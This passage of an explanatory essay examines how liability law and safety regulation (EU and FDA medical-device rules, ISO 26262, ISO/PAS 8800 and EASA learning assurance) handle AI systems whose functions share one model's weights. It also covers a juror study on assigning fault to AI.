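Responsibility could instead go to whoever controls each stage of the supply chain. The Product Liability Directive partly works this way, since a manufacturer is liable for the components it installs or approves, and for software defects that arise while it can still supply updates. Control is usually easier to prove than intention because contracts and update records document it, and the party in control can usually fix the problem. But that party may not have caused the defect. The hospital lost control of its expert when it handed it over, though its records might have caused the error. Under the directive,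 both parties can be liable.

For cases with many suppliers, Hilbert suggests borrowing from the American law on cleaning up polluted sites. Each contributor would be liable for a share unless it proved otherwise. This would help an injured person who couldn't tell the suppliers apart, but it could be harsh on the hospital, which might have to prove, without access to the full model, that its expert was not the cause. He also suggests a common fund like the American one for vaccine injuries, which makes about 60% of its awards through settlements, with no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A fund compensates people without deciding who was at fault, so it may give each supplier less reason to be careful.

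Much of the explanation a court needs concerns people's choices rather than a model's internal parts. The developer can explain what data it used, how it tested doses, and why it released the app without a dose limit. Experts can also vary the question to see, for example, whether the app confuses millilitres with milligrams for other medicines. Hilbert would presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The company would then have to show that it had taken adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

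Such an explanation would probably be enough for the patient's claim against the developer. It might not be enough to decide the developer's claim against the hospital, where a reliable account of what each expert did would be valuable. Current methods may not provide one, since two investigators can each correct the same answer by altering a different group of neurons.

### Blaming the AI system itself

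All these proposals assign responsibility to people or organizations, because an AI system is not a legal person and can't pay damages. Blycha and colleagues note that in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Jurors may still think the system was at fault. Nguyen and colleagues investigated what happens to that blame when the law requires jurors to place it elsewhere.

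In one study, 199 Americans acted as jurors, each in two of four invented cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. They divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. Of the 190 participants who passed the checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the system some fault in at least one. One participant assigned the system 65% of the fault for deleting business data and saw no reason to blame the company separately.

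This happened more often when the company had helped to cause the harm. The AI system received some fault in 40% of responses about the manuscript and 37% about the lost data, but only 16% about the kidnapping and 10% about the weight-loss plan. Participants who saw everyday AI systems as more humanlike were hardly more likely to give the system a larger share. People therefore don't seem to need to believe that the system has a mind to blame it.

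The researchers then told the participants that an AI system can't bear legal fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants who had given identical first answers about the manuscript changed them in different ways:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | Excluded |
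| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | Excluded |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | Excluded |

Participant A moved the system's entire share to the company. Participant B scaled up the other three shares proportionally to total 100%. Participant C blamed the company less than before and the victim much more. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the law deducted the victim's share of fault, the victim would recover $90,000 under participant A's answer and $75,000 under participant C's. Under contributory negligence, a stricter American rule, a victim with any share of fault receives nothing.

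Nguyen and colleagues call a shift towards the victim or the user "blame leakage". It occurred in 71 of 97 responses (73%) when the baseline moved the system's whole share to the company, and in 26 of 95 (27%) when the baseline scaled up the remaining shares in proportion. The lower figure is better evidence that people shift blame unfairly, because the higher one also includes participants like B, who kept the same proportions. Some participants may also have just changed their minds, which the study could not check because no comparison group repeated the task with the AI system still included.

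The researchers suggest making anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care jointly and severally liable. The victim could then collect full compensation from the company even if jurors had shifted blame to a user with no money. This would not help when jurors shift blame to the victim, because the court would still deduct the victim's share.

A rule for employees could deal with both problems. In one Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court added the two together. A court that treated an AI system the same way would let jurors assign the system a share of the fault, then add that share to the company's. This would match participant A's answer, and the victim would not recover less if some jurors blamed the machine. For some discrimination claims, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions instead divides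 responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

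## Safety rules that divide software into modules

Liability law mostly determines who pays after an injury, whereas safety regulators must decide beforehand which software to check. Some of their rules let a company divide its product into modules and submit only certain modules for review. This suits ordinary programs, where each module has its own code, but dividing a product this way is harder when one neural network uses the same weights for several functions.

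Suppose a company sells clinics an assistant built on one general language model. Patients use it to book appointments, and doctors use it to get suggested diagnoses. The two functions have separate screens and instructions, but the same weights produce every answer.

### Medical modules in the EU

In the EU, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis. The maker's label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation establish this intention. *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), whose members represent the EU countries, explains how to apply this test. It revises a 2019 document and isn't legally binding. Mondaq's *EU confirms app stores and developers are subject to medical device laws* (2025) notes that the revision develops the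 guidance on modular software.

A single product can contain both medical and non-medical modules. In MDCG's examples, software that recommends diagnoses for individual patients is a medical device, but a system for scheduling hospital appointments is not. A company that combines the two in one product could therefore put the diagnosis module under device law and leave the scheduling module out. The company decides where the boundary lies, but it has to tell users clearly which modules device law covers.

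The diagnosis module would be in at least class IIa, the second lowest of four risk classes. If decisions based on a wrong suggestion were reasonably likely to cause a death, the module would be in class III, the highest. Risk affects the class but not whether software is a medical device, so the booking module doesn't become one just because a mistake could hurt someone, or because the model behind it could diagnose diseases if asked.

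The boundary between administrative and medical modules can depend on the company's plans rather than on the model, so two modules running the same weights could be classified differently. Suppose a patient writes, "I've had chest pain since this morning. Can I come on Thursday?" A module that only offers free times is administrative. If the company designed it to judge from the symptoms how soon the patient needs a doctor, it would probably have a medical purpose, because it would be interpreting medical information to guide care.

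MDCG also requires the modules to be safe in combination, and it doesn't let a company exclude a non-medical function that the medical module needs. For example, if doctors use a diagnosis module through another platform's screens, the module's maker has to evaluate those screens even though the platform is not a medical device.

MDCG's chapter on modules doesn't cover two modules that share a trained model. By the same reasoning, though, the diagnosis module's assessment should include the whole model, not just part of it, since the module can't run without it. The company could still exclude the calendar and the appointment reminders.

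### Products with several functions in the US

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides products by function. Its *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) defines a function as a distinct purpose, so a product that stores, transfers and analyses data has three functions, however its code is organized. Under a 2016 law, the FDA can't regulate a non-medical software function as a device merely because it is in the same product as a medical one. But it can assess how the non-medical function affects the medical one.

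If the assistant's diagnosis function needs FDA review before sale and its booking function does not, the company has to determine whether booking affects the safety or effectiveness of diagnosis and, if so, whether the effect could be harmful. The FDA suggests checking whether the functions share code, memory or a processor, and whether one supplies data to the other. The diagnosis function can't run without the weights it shares with booking, so it would be odd to treat the functions as independent, even though weights are not code in the usual sense. If harm is possible, the company has to describe the effect in its application, analyse the hazard and test the product accordingly.

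In the clinic's assistant, the language model is the diagnostic algorithm, so it differs from a phone, which only runs such an algorithm. The company might still argue that a general language model is only a platform, and the FDA doesn't regulate general-purpose computing platforms. But the FDA can assess a platform's effects. In one of its examples, the maker of an app that looks for skin cancer in photographs has to show that the phone's camera and processor are good enough.

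Software whose functions share weights can still comply with the FDA's policy. The policy recommends separating functions "to the extent possible", because separation makes the medical function easier to review. If a company can't separate them, it should explain how they depend on each other and add controls to reduce the risk.

While the weights stay fixed, booking an appointment doesn't change the model that later suggests a diagnosis. Booking could still slow a diagnosis down by using the same processor, or leave misleading text in a record that both functions read. Updates are a bigger problem. Suppose the company retrains the model on booking conversations and then repeats a test of 1,000 diagnoses. The number of correct answers rises from 920 to 925, but on the 50 heart attacks in the test it falls from 46 to 38. An update meant for bookings has made the assistant more dangerous, even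 though its total score improved.

Under the FDA's policy, the company must assess whether a change to the booking function could significantly affect the function the FDA reviewed, and it may need to apply again. A list of the changed weights would help little with this assessment. The company would have to repeat its diagnosis tests, including separate tests for the most dangerous conditions.

The FDA's rule for reporting injuries doesn't depend on finding the function at fault. A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury if the available information reasonably suggests that its product may have caused it.

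### Where the company can draw a boundary

The company has several ways to keep booking and diagnosis apart:

| Boundary | What it achieves | What remains shared |
|---|---|---|
| Separate screens and instructions | Patients normally see only the booking function | All the weights |
| A filter on booking replies | Stops the diagnoses that it recognizes | All the weights |
| Two copies of the model | Engineers can update one copy without changing the other | Any flaw in the original weights |
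| Two separately trained models | Each has its own weights | Possibly training data and patient records |

The filter is a separate part with a job that engineers can specify and test. They could give it 1,000 booking replies, 100 of which contain a diagnosis, and count the diagnoses it misses and the harmless replies it blocks. They can do this without knowing how the language model produces a diagnosis.

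The weights of an ordinary model have no comparable boundary. The company can't label some attention heads as booking heads and leave them out of the medical assessment, because most heads seem to do several things and their effects depend on other parts of the model. A model trained to have separable modules would offer a better boundary, but in designs such as GRAM the main network still runs for every function.

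### Unit tests and interference in cars

ISO 26262 is an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. It rates safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Software with no safety requirement needs only ordinary quality management.

The standard doesn't apply to clinics, but a carmaker could put a similar assistant in its dashboards to book garage appointments and diagnose faults such as failing brakes. The diagnosis function might need a safety rating, because a driver could rely on a wrong answer and keep driving, but the booking function probably wouldn't.

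Under ISO 26262, engineers divide software into units small enough to test alone, and trace each safety requirement to the units that fulfil it. They test each unit against its specification, look for unintended functions, and measure how much of the code the tests run. If a conventional program has a rule for brake pads thinner than 3 mm and no test uses a pad that thin, the measurement shows that the rule never ran.

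A language model runs much the same code for every prompt. One request for a garage appointment could run all the code that a brake diagnosis uses, so full code coverage would be almost no evidence that the model diagnoses brakes correctly. Engineers could trace the requirement to warn about failing brakes to the trained model, but not to a unit inside it. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) attributes such difficulties to the standard's designers not having machine learning in mind.

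ISO 26262 also has rules for systems that combine software with different safety ratings, with the criteria set out in the standard's ninth part (ISO, 2018). Engineers can develop all the software to the highest rating, or show that the lower-rated software can't disturb the rest. The standard calls this freedom from interference. *A question about ISO26262* (Haworth, 2017) quotes the 2011 definition, under which no element's failure may cause another to fail in a way that could violate a safety requirement.

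Haworth suspected that the definition was narrower than intended. Read literally, it covers only disturbances that begin with a failure. If retraining improves garage bookings as planned but makes brake diagnoses worse, the booking function has not failed, so the definition does not cover the damage, even though a sensible engineer would want to prevent it.

To show freedom from interference, engineers carry out a dependent failure analysis. Analog Devices' *Freedom from interference control of mixed ASIL criticalities* describes examining every sub-part of a design to see whether a failure in an unrated part could spread to a rated one. This takes a lot of work even when the sub-parts are known, and functions that share weights have no separate parts to examine.

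Using two copies of the model would solve part of the problem, because engineers could retrain the booking copy without changing the diagnosis copy. But dependent failures also include those with a common cause, as Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* explains. The two copies would share any flaw in the original model, so both could misread dates even if neither interfered with the other.

The carmaker could instead give the whole model the higher safety rating. It would then not need to separate booking from diagnosis, but it would have to meet the stricter requirements for a model whose weights don't divide into testable units.

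ISO 26262 also requires carmakers and suppliers to agree in writing on who will do which safety work and supply which evidence. This agreement gives each company a role in the model's safety work, even if nobody can assign such a role to an attention head.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and a stop-sign detector

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), a newer specification numbered ISO/PAS 8800, adapts the rules for vehicles to AI. Under it, ISO 26262 still governs hardware faults and conventional software errors. The new specification also covers systems that work as built but not well enough, such as a camera that misses signs in fog.

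ISO considers uses of AI too varied and fast-changing for one set of detailed requirements. Each project must instead argue, with evidence, that its own system is safe. ISO lists a trained model as an example of an "AI element", so engineers can assess the whole model as a single item.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the specification for a network that detects road signs in video. The network must detect stop signs within 80 metres on the vehicle's path in 95% of frames, and place them within 1.2 metres of their true position. It must also rarely report a sign that isn't there. Hawkins combines these requirements into one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which accounts for missed signs, false detections and errors in position. The network must meet this target over set ranges of rain, fog, glare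 and damage to the sign.

The evidence then comes from several stages of development:

- Data: the engineers begin with about 52,000 images from German roads, remove signs that aren't used in the UK, and add artificial rain where they have too few examples.
- Training: they record which designs they tried, why they chose one, and how its performance changed.
- Testing: people who did not develop the model assemble a separate set of images, with extra examples of difficult conditions.

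Hawkins describes finding a sign and classifying it as separate functions. The chosen network, a YOLO ("you only look once") model, does both together, and the precision target applies to the combined result. So nobody has to find separate groups of weights for locating and classifying signs.

A boundary outside the network still helps. A processing step can reject images that are too dark or noisy, or that show signs of camera damage, before they reach the network. The vehicle can then switch to a safe mode. The network's engineers can assume that it won't receive such images, much as the clinic's engineers could rely on a filter to stop some replies.

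ISO/PAS 8800 requires engineers to analyse the safety of the system's outputs and, "where reasonably practicable", of its architectural elements. It also has an optional annex on identifying software units in systems based on neural networks. But Hawkins's safety case depends mainly on the data, the training record and the tests of the whole detector.

### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach to machine learning "learning assurance". Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. Learning assurance adds steps for data and training, which turns the V into a W. In EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), a project with the company Daedalean, a fundamental requirement was that a model's performance guarantees still hold after the model moves from the development computer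 to the aircraft. For instance, if engineers round the weights to fit the aircraft's hardware, they have to show that the rounded model still performs well enough.

EASA describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within a declared range of conditions. The evidence includes requirements, robustness tests, version control, monitoring in use, and checks that the data are accurate and representative. As with the sign detector, engineers assess the trained model by what went into it and how it behaves, without needing each internal part to have a separate function.

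These rules are still developing. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025) reports that they cover AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team, and that EASA plans a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

The clinic could borrow this approach and set separate targets for booking and diagnosis, even though one model performs both. It could require the assistant to flag a certain share of heart attacks, test this for patients of different ages, and repeat the tests after every update. The evidence about data would be much harder to provide. The sign detector's engineers knew their 43 classes of sign and could remove unsuitable images, but a company that buys a general language model didn't choose its training texts and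 may not know what they contain. Patients and doctors can also type anything, so their inputs are far harder to define than a range of fog.

### Whether tests can replace traceability

Critics doubt that this kind of evidence can replace tracing requirements through code. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* points out that traditional safety cases depend on reasoning systematically about how each part can fail. A neural network has no source code to audit in the usual sense, and standard techniques such as injecting faults don't apply straightforwardly.

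Tests also provide limited evidence about rare failures. If a system fails independently with probability p on each test, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n ≈ 3/p

After 3,000 tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. To show that it is below one in a million, they need about 3 million tests without a failure, and the result holds only if the tests resemble real use.

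Failures may not be independent either. If the sign detector missed each frame independently with a probability of 5%, the chance of missing five in a row would be about 1 in 3 million. But neighbouring frames show the same sign in the same fog, so a network that misses one is more likely to miss the next. A network with a low average error rate on separate images could therefore still make a dangerous run of errors.

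One reply is that engineers can sometimes prove more than tests show. ISO (2023) distinguishes between demonstrating a network's robustness statistically and proving it through formal analysis. Hawkins combines tests with formal verification and reports that the chosen detector met its target up to a haze level of 0.5. This approach is valuable for changes that engineers can define mathematically, such as added haze, but it would be much harder to define every way a patient might describe chest pain.

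Another reply is that ISO/PAS 8800 keeps traceability but moves it to the data. Engineers must link each data requirement to a safety requirement. For example, a requirement to detect signs in fog leads to a requirement for foggy images, and then to tests in fog. An auditor who follows these links can catch an important kind of mistake, such as forgetting about fog. But the links don't show whether the network learned to recognize the sign or something that usually appears beside it. Tests with the sign removed or moved could expose some of these shortcuts, but only those that someone thinks to test for.

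Repairs also take more work to check under the new approach. In a conventional program, engineers can use traceability to find which units a correction affects and concentrate their tests there. If the sign detector fails in fog and the engineers retrain it on more foggy images, any of its other abilities may change. They have to test it again in rain, glare and clear weather, because they can't tell from the weights which earlier results still hold.
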